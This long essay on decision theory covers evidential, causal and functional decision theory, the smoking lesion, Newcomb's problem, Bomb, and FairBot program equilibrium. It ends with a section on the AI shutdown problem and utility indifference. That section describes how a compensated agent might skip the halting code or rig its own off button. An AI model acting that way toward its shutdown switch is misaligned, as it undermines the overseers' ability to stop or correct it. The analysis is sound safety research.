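Defenders of EDT start by asking how the lesion makes people smoke. The most plausible answer is that it gives them a craving, and people can usually tell when they have a craving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the population has the lesion. Of these people 90% crave cigarettes, against 10% of the rest. Among cravers 80% smoke, against 20% of others. Cancer strikes 80% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it, whether or not they smoke. In a population of 1,000, this gives:

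| | Smokers | Of whom get cancer | Abstainers | Of whom get cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crave cigarettes | 400 | 292 (73%) | 100 | 73 (73%) |
| Don't crave them | 100 | 17 (17%) | 400 | 68 (17%) |
| *Everyone* | 500 | 309 (61.8%) | 500 | 141 (28.2%) |

As before, let smoking add 1 to utility and cancer take away 10. Someone who knows only the bottom row should abstain according to EDT:

V(smoke) = 1 − 10 × 0.618 = −5.18

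V(abstain) = −10 × 0.282 = −2.82

But someone who feels a craving belongs in the top row, where smokers and abstainers get cancer equally often:

V(smoke) = 1 − 10 × 0.73 = −6.3

V(abstain) = −10 × 0.73 = −7.3

EDT now recommends smoking. The craving was bad news, but lighting the cigarette adds nothing to it.

Ellery Eells developed this defence in the early 1980s, and Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the general argument. Let T be a full description of a person's beliefs and desires. Eells assumed that a lesion can influence what a rational person does only through T, so that

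P(smoke | T and lesion) = P(smoke | T and no lesion)

For a craver in the example, both sides are 0.8. It follows that once people know T, smoking tells them nothing more about the lesion, and therefore nothing more about cancer:

P(cancer | smoke and T) = P(cancer | T)

Eells thought the same argument worked for Newcomb's problem, where it would lead EDT to recommend taking both boxes. Ahmed uses the defence more selectively. In his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, he defends one-boxing but accepts that EDT recommends smoking. He relies on the premises that the lesion leads to smoking only through the person's current beliefs and desires, and that the person knows enough about these.

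There is good reason to treat the two puzzles differently. Neal's conditions for Newcomb's problem rule out any self-knowledge that would change how accurate you think the predictor is in your case. The usual lesion story has no such condition. It gives a correlation across the population but doesn't specify how much of that correlation remains for someone who knows their own cravings.

If Ahmed's defence works, EDT already recommends both taking one box and smoking. *Functional Decision Theory* starts from these two judgements, so a person who holds both would not need a new theory to fit them.

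### Different lesions, different advice

Both of Ahmed's premises are open to question. People misjudge their own desires, and a lesion might influence behaviour without anyone noticing. Bas van Fraassen suggested a lesion that affects whether an intention to smoke results in smoking. To put numbers on this, suppose that 85% of the cravers with the lesion smoke but only 35% of the cravers without it, which still makes 80% overall. The probabilities then depend on which version of the story a person is in:

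| What the person knows | Cancer if they smoke | Cancer if they abstain | EDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about their cravings | 61.8% | 28.2% | abstain |
| They seem to have a craving, and such impressions are right 90% of the time | 71.5% | 55.8% | abstain |
| The same, but right 95% of the time | 72.3% | 63.3% | smoke |
| They definitely have a craving | 73% | 73% | smoke |
| They definitely have a craving, but the lesion also acts unnoticed | 76.9% | 57.3% | abstain |

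CDT recommends smoking in every row. EDT recommends abstaining whenever smoking raises the probability of cancer by more than 10 percentage points, because the pleasure is worth a tenth as much as avoiding cancer. *Functional Decision Theory* values the pleasure at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000, so with its figures a rise of more than 0.1 points would be enough. EDT would then recommend smoking only if people's impressions of their cravings were right more than about 99.95% of the time. The tickle defence is therefore much weaker when the stakes are so unequal.

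Ahmed replies to the last row that if a lesion interferes between the decision and the act, the person cannot choose whether to smoke, only whether to try. Trying reveals nothing beyond the craving, so the probability of cancer is 73% whether they try or not, and EDT recommends trying. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on Ahmed's book, Schwarz accepts this reply but is more worried about the premise that people know their own desires. Decision theory requires a rational person's choices to fit their beliefs and desires, but that doesn't mean the person can say what those are. Many psychologists think that people often act on desires they don't recognize.

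Ahmed suggests that such people would discover the desire by deliberating, since someone who finds they are about to smoke learns that they want to. Schwarz objects that they would learn this too late to affect the decision, because anyone certain that they will smoke has already decided, and for anyone still undecided, smoking remains bad news.

Schwarz then fills in the story so that EDT clearly recommends abstaining. A gene causes cancer and also a desire to smoke so strong that its carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. You don't have the gene, but you don't know this, and you only mildly prefer to smoke. Everyone with the gene smokes, so if you abstain you can be confident that you don't have it. Schwarz thinks abstaining is clearly bad advice here. But the added details link your choice to the gene about as closely as a near-perfect predictor links the choice of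 boxes to the money, so someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem might well abstain in this version. The wide agreement that you should smoke was about a vaguer story, which most readers probably fill in with an ordinary craving.

A lesion could also affect how people reason. Johannes Treutlein and Caspar Oesterheld distinguish three things a cause of someone's action might alter: their beliefs, their desires and their decision algorithm. The tickle defence covers only the first two. Eells thought that a person would expect their training and other influences on their rationality to overwhelm any effect on their decision algorithm. But we can stipulate that the lesion makes people favour CDT. Smoking because "it can't cause cancer anyway" would then be a sign of the lesion, even for someone who knew all their desires, and EDT would recommend abstaining.

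Even in a formal model, EDT's advice depends on how the puzzle is set up. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) models a gene that causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, and uses EDT to derive the advice not to smoke. If the gene affects smoking only through that desire, EDT gives this advice only to someone who has not yet taken their own desire into account.

### Learning about oneself by deliberating

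Deliberation might reveal a person's desires before they decide, but Brian Skyrms modelled the process for Newcomb's problem and found that it can get stuck. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) explains why. An undecided follower of EDT moves towards whichever option currently looks better, which at first is taking one box. As they become surer that they will take one box, they learn about their own attitudes, and their choice becomes weaker evidence of what the predictor did. With the usual payoffs, the two options are equally good once taking one box raises the probability of the million by only 0.001. In Skyrms's model, deliberation stops at this tie. EDT then permits either choice, while CDT permits only taking both boxes, so the two theories still disagree.

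Huttegger replies that a tie is no reason to stop examining oneself. If the person continues, the remaining link between choice and prediction keeps weakening until EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. Huttegger limits this result to people who think that only their beliefs, desires and decision rule determine what they do. It can fail for someone who thinks the predictor knows more about how they choose than they do. Someone who suspected they had an unnoticed lesion would be in a similar position.

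David Lewis objected that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational, including those who can't quite tell how strong their desires are. Huttegger answers that CDT is demanding too, because its followers must weigh every relevant causal hypothesis, and that a fair comparison uses the best version of each theory. This is a sensible way to compare theories in the abstract, but critics of EDT liked the smoking lesion because it seemed realistic, and real smokers misjudge their cravings.

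Khan tested Huttegger's approach on a problem it was not built for, in which a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and fleeing has a small disadvantage. EDT without deliberation recommends staying, while a deliberating causal theorist flees with a probability slightly below a half. Huttegger's process leads to the same choice in Newcomb's problem no matter how the link weakens, but in the Damascus problem the outcome depends on how it weakens, and under one plausible version the process gives no firm answer. Khan concludes that the approach needs more work before it can fully reconcile EDT with CDT.

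### Adjusting EDT to pass the test

Price defends EDT without relying on Coco's knowledge of his own desires. If Coco gives up chocolate, he will do so to avoid a sign of migraine. The statistics about people who don't eat chocolate come mostly from people who didn't want any, and nobody knows how often migraine follows for people who abstain for Coco's reason. So Price thinks Coco should ignore the correlation and eat the chocolate. His argument applies the general rule that one should judge probabilities on all one's evidence, including one's own reasons.

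Dohrn objects that the same argument would lead Paul to ignore the link between being a psychopath and pressing Egan's button, and so to press it. Dohrn instead proposes replacing the misleading probabilities with invented ones. Coco knows that eating chocolate makes no difference to whether he has a migraine coming. If he gives migraine different probabilities for eating and not eating it, he must be misjudging at least one of them. For this decision, he should therefore use the same probability for both options, by default the average of the two.

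Suppose that a migraine is worth −100 to Coco and chocolate +1, and that the probability of migraine is 0.9 if he eats chocolate and 0.2 if he doesn't. These are the values on each approach:

| | Eat chocolate | Don't eat it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary EDT | −89 | −20 |
| EDT with the average, 0.55, for both | −54 | −55 |

Dohrn's average gives the verdict most people want, but so would any other probability used for both options, because chocolate then wins by 1. Medical cases therefore cannot show that the average is the right choice. Dohrn chooses the number partly by looking at Egan's case. Dohrn rejects using Paul's present, low probability of being a psychopath, because Paul would then press the button, and allows him to give extra weight to the higher probability if he is worried about the risk.

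The average also depends on how we list the options. Suppose that Paul's probability of being a psychopath is 0.9 if he presses and 0.01 if he does anything else. With two options the average is 0.455, and he should not press. If we list ten ways of not pressing, such as sitting still and leaving the room, the average falls to about 0.09, which makes pressing the better choice with the payoffs used earlier. Dohrn can avoid this by letting Paul use 0.9 for every option. But if a theorist can adjust the number to suit the case, getting that case right gives the theory little support.

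Passing the smoking lesion test is weak support for any theory, whether or not the theory was modified to pass it. If the lesion works through a craving that people can feel, ordinary EDT passes too. In versions where ordinary EDT recommends abstaining, it is less clear that a good theory should recommend smoking.

### Counting what the chooser already knows

The debate raised a question that is useful in other cases too. What does a choice reveal beyond what the chooser already knows? In the game show version of Newcomb's problem, the philosophy student's choice reveals nothing new about the box. In a prisoner's dilemma between similar people, each player should ask how much their choice adds to what they already know about their shared habits and opinions. It may add very little, but with Lewis's payoffs, EDT recommends cooperating even if only a very weak link between the players' choices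 remains.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, constructed a case against EDT in which knowing one's desires does not break the link. A fair coin has already been tossed, and John's captors will torture him if and only if it landed tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make the light red in any later round. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he would make the same choice each time. He now sees a red light.

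If John doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 0.9. If he does pay, he may already have paid in the first round, in which case this red light gives no information about whether he will be tortured. In one version, where the brightness of the light differs between rounds, his probability of torture if he pays is about 0.867. EDT therefore recommends paying as long as John cares enough about avoiding torture, although payers are tortured just as often as everyone else. CDT and FDT both recommend keeping the dollar.

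Isaacs and Levinstein think their case shows that EDT can recommend paying merely to improve the news, which the better-known cases did not show. Their story is much stranger than the smoking lesion, and they acknowledge that requiring choices to be ratifiable would plausibly change EDT's advice. But they specify what John knows when he chooses, so a defender of EDT cannot answer by supposing that John has noticed a craving.

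## Does functional decision theory work outside the puzzles that inspired it?

Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends keeping the dollar in Isaacs and Levinstein's torture case and taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends only the first, and evidential decision theory (EDT) only the second. Supporters of FDT say that it reaches both verdicts with one rule and also succeeds in cases where CDT and EDT both fail.

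### Choosing the output of a procedure

FDT grew out of two earlier proposals. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (2009) tells an agent to pick the best policy, or plan for what to do after each possible observation. The agent judges policies by the probabilities it had before it observed anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (2010) tells an agent to choose as if it were determining the result of the calculation it is carrying out. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the peer-reviewed paper on FDT by Levinstein and Soares (2020), describes FDT as a generalization of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's.

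The rule borrows the "do" notation of causal diagrams. Let F be the output of the agent's decision procedure, given what the agent believes and has observed. The value of an act A is then

W(A) = P(S1 | do(F = A)) × u(A, S1) + P(S2 | do(F = A)) × u(A, S2) + …

Functional decision theory's formula has do(F = A) where causal decision theory's has do(A). A causal theorist imagines a different act and leaves alone everything the act does not affect, while a functional theorist imagines the decision procedure reaching a different answer and also changes whatever else depends on that answer.

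*Functional Decision Theory* calls this relation subjunctive dependence and explains it with calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but both depend on the same sum, so it makes little sense to imagine one giving a different answer while the other stays the same. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and the colour of one would not have changed if the other had been green. A predictor who has accurately modelled your reasoning is like a calculator working on the same sum as you, but a lesion is not, because it doesn't calculate anything.

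### The three advertised cases

In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on the output of your decision procedure, so FDT gives the same figures as EDT and recommends taking one box. In the smoking lesion problem, cancer does not depend on that output, so FDT recommends smoking, as CDT does.

The third case is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in a desert. A driver will take you to the city only if she believes that you will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine when you arrive. She cannot make you pay, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying is as bad for you as losing $1,000,000. Once you are in the city, CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money. People who know they will reason this way cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver nearly always leaves them behind. If she is equally accurate about honest promises, FDT gives

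W(pay) = 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990

W(keep the money) = 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −990,000

and recommends paying. This calculation gives weight to dying in the desert, which someone standing at the cash machine knows did not happen. FDT inherits this feature from updateless decision theory, and much of the controversy about FDT is about it.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the hitchhiker's choice has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 behind in that problem, even when you can see the million. Many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares think this shows how easily framing sways such intuitions, and they suggest that people may pay the driver because keeping the money feels like a betrayal. They offer no evidence for that explanation.

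The three verdicts only weakly support FDT, because its inventors knew all three cases when they wrote the rule. Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it.

### Newer cases

Levinstein and Soares use a different case against EDT. A rumour says that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. She sends you a letter asking for $1,000 only if the house is sound and you will pay, or if it has termites and you won't. You know all this, and the letter arrives.

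Given the letter, paying proves that the house is sound and refusing proves that it has termites, so EDT recommends paying. But people who would pay have termites just as often as people who would refuse. The first group receives the letter only when the house is sound, and the second only when it has termites. FDT recommends refusing, because paying costs an extra $1,000 whether or not there are termites. The tickle defence doesn't help EDT here, because complete knowledge of your own desires would not change its advice. This makes the case a better test of EDT than the smoking lesion, though CDT passes it too.

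Yudkowsky and Soares argue against CDT with Ahmed's version of Death in Damascus, in which Death perfectly predicts which city you will choose and waits for you there. Survival is worth $1,000 to you. For $1 you can buy a random coin, which even Death cannot predict, and let it choose your city. The coin raises your chance of survival from zero to one half. But CDT treats Death's location as independent of your choice, so it values the better of the two cities at $500 or more and the coin at $499, and advises against buying. FDT recommends buying the coin, as most people probably would. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee's report on the 2017 paper, Schwarz replies that most causal decision theorists would not agree that CDT gets this case wrong.

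*Cheating Death in Damascus* introduces a case in which you can also climb Mount Olympus. Wherever Death is, climbing is worse than going to either city. But Death always predicts correctly, so climbers get $500 and everyone else gets nothing. FDT recommends climbing, which CDT cannot do. The paper presents such verdicts as much less contentious than the one on Newcomb's problem. However, as with Lewis's prisoner's dilemma, the case will not persuade anyone who takes both of Newcomb's boxes because of dominance.

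FDT's verdicts on Egan's two cases depend on how one draws the diagram. For the psychopath button, Levinstein and Soares assume that being a psychopath consists in how one would decide. If Paul's procedure told him to press, he would be a psychopath, so FDT tells him not to press. For the assassin with the brain lesion, they assume that the lesion works around the procedure and sometimes overrides it. In their version, a fifth of the population has the lesion and always misses, which is worth −30, while everyone else always hits, which is worth 10. Whenever the procedure is in control, shooting is worth

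0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

and FDT recommends it. A note in the paper says that one could model the psychopath button in the same way. FDT would then tell Paul to press if he was confident enough that he was not a psychopath, which is the advice that Egan found plainly irrational. The diagram is one of the theory's degrees of freedom, and the stories do not settle how to draw it.

The assassin case also weakens a favourite argument for FDT, that its followers end up better off. In the population described, two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so shooters lose about 17 on average, while people who don't shoot lose nothing. Levinstein and Soares answer that this is due to factors outside FDT's control, which is much the same defence that two-boxers give for their empty boxes.

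### A predictor who goes by nationality

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects to FDT's treatment of Newcomb's problem itself. Suppose that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and that the predictor looks only at nationality. She isn't running your decision procedure or anything like it, so her forecast is merely correlated with your choice, and FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting a choice are like this. If so, FDT recommends taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though the problem was supposed to show the merits of taking one.

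FDT's defenders accept that its followers should take both boxes if the predictor goes only by a trait such as eye colour or nationality. *Cheating Death in Damascus* says this about a blue-eyed agent. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) says it about a Scot, and adds that a Scot who takes one box is overestimating the predictor. MacAskill replies that this gives up much of the theory's motivation, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made the prediction.

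The example is weaker than it looks, because EDT also recommends taking both boxes. Like the philosophy student in the game show, an English chooser who knows how the predictor works can infer that the opaque box is probably empty, and her choice gives her no further evidence. A hidden trait makes a harder case. If the predictor tests for a gene that 99.9% of two-boxers and hardly any one-boxers carry, and you don't know whether you have it, EDT recommends taking one box. FDT recommends taking both, although one-boxers nearly always leave rich, as they do in the original problem.

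A defender of FDT can say that the correlation comes from people who choose in other ways. Everyone who follows FDT takes both boxes in this situation, with or without the gene, so their choice does not indicate whether they have it. Those who lack the gene get $1,001,000. This is a good reply, and it needs no special exception for the gene. But it means FDT agrees with one-boxers only when the predictor has tracked their reasoning. FDT does not support taking one box simply because one-boxers get rich.

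FDT also one-boxes more often than MacAskill suggests, because people are rarely sure how a predictor works. Suppose you give probability r to the predictor having modelled your reasoning with 99% accuracy, and otherwise think she used some trait your reasoning does not affect. Levinstein and Soares's general formula averages over such possibilities. Taking one box then gains r × $980,000 and costs $1,000, so FDT recommends it whenever r is above about 0.001.

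This partly answers another of MacAskill's objections. He imagines a series of predictors that begins with a simple physical process and gradually becomes more like a person who models the chooser. At some point FDT must switch from taking two boxes to taking one, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much. But if the chooser is unsure which kind of predictor she faces, the advantage of taking one box grows gradually with r. Only her final choice changes abruptly, as happens in every theory that compares expected utilities. The calculation still assumes that there is a fact about which predictors model the chooser's reasoning, which MacAskill doubts.

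### Supposing that a sum came out differently

To apply FDT, you have to ask what would happen if your decision procedure gave an answer it does not give. But the procedure is a mathematical function. If it outputs "one box" in this situation, supposing it outputs "two boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336.

Schwarz explains that this is a serious problem because anything can be derived from an impossible assumption, which is how mathematicians reach an absurdity in a proof by contradiction. If FDT recommended two boxes, the opaque box would be empty, but by the same logic it would also contain a million and a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares want you to imagine only that the box is empty, but they have no general rule for leaving out the other results. They call the lack of a satisfactory account of how to reason from such assumptions FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.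 Levinstein and Soares say that FDT needs this account to succeed, and also needs an account of when two different procedures are similar enough to count.

MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which procedure a physical system is running. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. It is doing the same sums as ours if the sign marks positive numbers in that country, but different ones if the sign means what it means to us. The physical object is the same either way, so which calculation it performs depends on how we read the display. FDT's advice could similarly depend on how we choose to read the predictor's notes.

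The gap also undermines FDT's claim to independent support. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Joyce's representation theorem, which supports both CDT and EDT, also covers FDT, but Schwarz doubts it. The theorem requires probabilities to remain consistent when an agent supposes an act, and it is hard to see how they could when the supposition contradicts arithmetic. It also requires that supposing an act makes the act certain. In some blackmail cases, supposing that FDT recommends refusing makes it likely that the agent is never blackmailed and so never refuses.

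Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's critique, replies that CDT is similarly incomplete, because it also takes the structure of the world as given. But Judea Pearl and others have worked out how to discover causal structure from observation and experiment, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no comparable method exists for subjunctive dependence. Demski is also willing to treat awkward cases as further requirements on the missing account of subjunctive dependence, instead of as objections to FDT. That is a reasonable way to design a theory, but it means theorists could shape the account to fit each new case.

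*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* tries to avoid impossible suppositions. Its agent starts from CDT's advice and looks for processes in the world that match its own decision-making, even if their inputs and outputs are labelled differently. The two calculators therefore match, whatever the minus sign means. The agent departs from CDT only if it finds a match that it can benefit from and can check by ordinary means, such as comparing code or testing many inputs. This makes the theory much more definite, but its advice depends on how good the agent is at finding matches.

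### Bomb and Procreation

In MacAskill's best-known counterexample, Bomb, you choose between two open boxes, Left and Right. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb, and taking that box will burn you to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to forecast your choice, and put the bomb in Left only if she forecast Right. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she forecast Right, and you can see the bomb. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn what you did.

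FDT recommends Left. If your procedure's output were "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have produced the same answer, so there would be no bomb and you would pay nothing. By FDT's calculation, a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning is better than a certain loss of $100, unless burning is worse for you than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. CDT and EDT both recommend Right. MacAskill thinks that in Bomb, FDT breaks a basic rule he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, that if you know exactly what each option will bring, you should take the one that brings the most.

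FDT gives its startling advice, to take Left despite the bomb, only if the simulated person saw a bomb too. A reader commenting on MacAskill's post points out that if the simulation faced an empty Left box, then seeing a bomb shows that the predictor made a mistake, and updateless reasoning also recommends Right.

Schwarz's counterexample, Procreation, involves no professional predictor. You are deciding whether to have children and know that they would make you miserable. You also have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a childless life is worth 100 to you, a miserable one 80, and never having existed 0. If FDT recommended against having children, there would be an even chance that your father had none. FDT therefore gives

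W(have children) = 80

W(don't) = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

and tells you to have children and be miserable. CDT starts from the fact that you exist and tells you not to. One reader replied on Schwarz's blog that the story is impossible, since a childless follower of FDT could not have had a father who reasoned in the same way. Schwarz answered that he meant the link between father and child to be strong but imperfect.

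### Which problems count as fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals on "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. Some limit like this is sensible. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026), a critical blog post, imagines a law under which the government tortures everyone who believes in FDT. Such a law would be a strong reason not to believe in FDT, but it wouldn't show whether FDT gives good advice in problems about boxes or blackmail.

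But the definition does not exclude everything Yudkowsky and Soares want to exclude. In a footnote, they describe a game that punishes anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of a particular FDT follower, so that follower always loses. The outcome seems to depend only on what each player does, yet they call the game unfair. They propose comparing how each theory's followers do against copies of themselves, but admit they cannot yet state the general principle behind this.

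In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), Schwarz adds a case called Newcomb's Revenge. A demon puts $1 million in the opaque box only if she finds that you would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes here, but habitual one-boxers get $1,000 and habitual two-boxers get $1,001,000. Under the definition this is unfair, because the payoff depends on behaviour in a different problem. Schwarz replies that the original demon also rewards a disposition that people had before she filled the box. Causal theorists add that their winnings in Newcomb's problem depend partly on what is already in the box, which they cannot affect. So the original puzzle is fair only if the contents of the box count as dependent on the choice, which is what FDT and CDT disagree about.

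The restriction is somewhat more useful for Procreation, a case people have argued about at length, as the title *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* indicates. The case stipulates that the father follows FDT, so it links only FDT's followers to his choice. If we apply the proposal about copies and give every child a father with the same theory, followers of CDT will fail to exist more often than followers of FDT, but those who do exist will be happier. Whether that makes CDT the worse theory depends on whether never existing counts as a loss. The restriction does not help with Bomb, where the contents of Left depend only on what you do when you see a bomb.

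### Judging policies instead of acts

Defenders of functional decision theory say that critics judge its choice in Bomb after the fact. Demski compares a person who finds the bomb to a gambler who loses a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one and then complains that the bet was foolish. But unlike the gambler, who has no decision left to make, the person in front of the boxes can still take Right and live.

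Demski argues more broadly that one should judge a policy by the probabilities that held before any observation. MacAskill worries that this would mean ignoring evidence, so that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but then found that they prefer hummus, would have to choose avocado. This objection fails because the best policy from the start was to try both and choose whichever tasted better. Following the best policy usually leads to the same act as choosing on current evidence. The acts differ when someone else's behaviour depends on what you would do in a situation you may never reach.

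Blackmail is the most realistic example. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a blackmailer who will cause you $1,000,000 of damage unless you pay $1,000, and who sends the threat only if she predicts that you will pay. An FDT agent refuses if she wrongly threatens 0.09% of the people who would refuse, because refusing then costs $900 on average, but pays if she wrongly threatens 0.11% of them, because the average cost rises to $1,100. CDT and EDT agents pay in both cases once the threat has arrived.

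Recent defenders treat the theory as mainly about policies, or commitments made in advance. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* compares Bomb to ransomware. A criminal who expects a company to refuse to pay does not attack it, so refusing is a good policy, even though it occasionally leads to disaster when the criminal guesses wrong. On this view, the policy that leads to burning to death in Bomb is still worth adopting because it nearly always saves $100.

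This reply has good independent support, because game theorists were studying threats and promises long before anyone proposed FDT. For example, people who reject insultingly low offers tend to receive better ones. But CDT can endorse the same policies. Everyone agrees that you should commit to paying the driver before she decides, if you can. MacAskill says that a causal theorist can call it rational to become someone who keeps such commitments and still call the later payment irrational. Schwarz adds that anyone who has truly bound themselves no longer makes a decision at the cash machine and only carries out a plan.

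So reading FDT as a theory of policies makes its advice easier to believe, but removes much of its disagreement with CDT. To preserve that disagreement, defenders would have to show that following the best policy is also rational for someone who never made a commitment and can see the bomb. The 2026 post expresses doubt that the word "rational" settles this. Schwarz also notes that changing what agents want can provide many of the same benefits. For example, a follower of CDT who is proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer will rarely receive threats.

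### Programs that read each other's code

Researchers have used the idea of linked decisions more successfully in games between computer programs. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* traces this work to Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), who let players submit programs that read each other's code before choosing. In the simplest version, a program cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if the other program's text is identical to its own, so one extra space in the code ends the cooperation. Mihály Bárász and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, overcame this problem in 2014 with programs that look for proofs about each other.

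In Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player can take or leave $1,000. A program called FairBot leaves the money if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will leave its money when playing against FairBot. Otherwise, FairBot takes the money.

When two FairBots with different code meet, each needs a proof about the other, which looks circular. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb resolves this by showing that if the axioms prove "if S is provable, then S is true", they also prove S. Here, S is the statement that both programs leave the money.

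1. Suppose that S is provable. Then each program can find a proof that the other will leave its money.
2. Each program therefore leaves its own money, so S is true.
3. The axioms are strong enough to prove steps 1 and 2, so they prove that if S is provable, then S is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, they prove S. Both programs find the proof and leave the money, and each player gets $1,000,000.

Nobody can exploit FairBot if the axioms prove only true statements. To win $1,001,000, a program would have to take the money even though FairBot had proved that the program would leave it. A program that always takes the money gets only $1,000, because FairBot takes its own too. So if both players submit FairBot, neither can gain by switching to another program. This result assumes unlimited time to search for proofs, but Andrew Critch (2019) extended it to programs with limited resources.

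These results make precise how two decisions can be linked when neither causes the other, without relying on impossible suppositions. But Tennenholtz's work is older than Dai's and Yudkowsky's theories and does not depend on either. A follower of CDT who had to choose a program would also have good reason to submit FairBot, because the other program will read whatever they submit.

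## Can an agent be made indifferent or deferential about its off switch?

Designers working on the shutdown problem want to settle in advance that an agent will not interfere with its off switch, much as a player who submits FairBot settles how it will behave before meeting an opponent. Some have tried to compensate the agent for a shutdown, so that it neither gains nor loses when someone presses the button. Others have tried to make the agent unsure what people want, so that it has a reason to let them decide.

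### Compensating the agent

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI whose makers hold a detonator in case the AI turns against them. A very capable AI could take control of the detonator or the person holding it, so Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to detonation.

Soares and colleagues, who included Armstrong, studied this idea in a model with three steps. The agent performs a first act, a. Its makers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent sees which. Finally the agent performs a second act, which may be to shut down. Let N be a utility function for the agent's normal work and S another that rewards shutting down safely. The agent's overall utility is

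U = N, if nobody presses the button

U = S + f(a), if somebody presses it

where f(a) is a correction:

f(a) = E(N | no press, a) − E(S | press, a)

E(N | no press, a) is the value of N that the agent expects if it does a and nobody presses the button. The correction pays the agent for the work it would have done and takes back whatever it expects to get from S. If somebody presses the button, the agent therefore expects

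E(S | press, a) + f(a) = E(N | no press, a)

which is also what it expects if nobody does. The probability of a press no longer matters to it.

In the earlier example, where finishing the work was worth 10 and shutdown 0, the correction is 10. If interfering would take even a minute away from its work, the agent will leave the button alone. Once the button is pressed, the second act cannot change f(a), so the agent takes the action with the highest value under S, which is to shut down.

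A fixed bonus of 10 would work equally well in this example. But it would be too small for an agent that won a lottery and could achieve much more by staying on, so the correction has to change with the agent's prospects. In a longer problem, designers would need a separate correction for every possible history.

The derivation doesn't depend on what N and S contain, so it works for any goals, including badly chosen ones. Problems arise when the agent can do more than change the probability of a press.

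### Successors and coin tosses

Soares and colleagues describe an agent that runs a building site and writes the software for its heavy machinery. Making the machines halt when someone presses the button takes a little extra time. With invented numbers, the agent's choice looks like this:

| | Write the halting code | Skip it |
|---|---|---|
| N, if nobody presses | 99.9 | 100 |
| S, if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
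| Correction | 99.9 | 1,100 |
| *S plus correction* | 99.9 | 100 |

The agent skips the code because the correction fully offsets its loss from the disaster that follows a press of the off switch. A worse disaster would only make the correction larger. For the same reason, the agent won't use any resources to repair a brake or an alarm that matters only during a shutdown.

A second failure is that the agent may arrange for its own button to be pressed when things go badly. Suppose N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E(N | no press, arm) is 10 and the agent builds the arm. An agent that cannot reach its button might instead commit itself to doing damage whenever N turns out low, so that people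 will press the button for it.

Soares and colleagues notice that this resembles EDT, and they repeat Lewis's complaint about managing the news. They suggest that the agent ask what would happen if nobody pressed the button, instead of what to expect given that nobody does. If something kept the button from going down, the coin would still be fair, and building the arm would be worth 5, the same as watching. They left the details to later work, but their suggestion shows that the distinction between causing and indicating, familiar from Newcomb's problem, is useful in a design problem that has no predictor.

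*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) distinguishes several aims of such methods. One is to make rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to influence it. Another is "effective disbelief", where the agent acts as if the event could never happen. The 2015 correction was meant to achieve the first aim but also produces effective disbelief, which explains both failures. An agent that acts as if nobody will ever press the button has no use for halting code. And if an arm is set to press the button when a coin lands tails, the agent acts as if the coin is certain to land heads.

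*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a more recent method that can modify any goal and meets four of the five requirements that Soares and colleagues listed. The remaining requirement, that new agents must also obey shutdown commands, still needs a separate extension.

### Giving the agent a reason to wait

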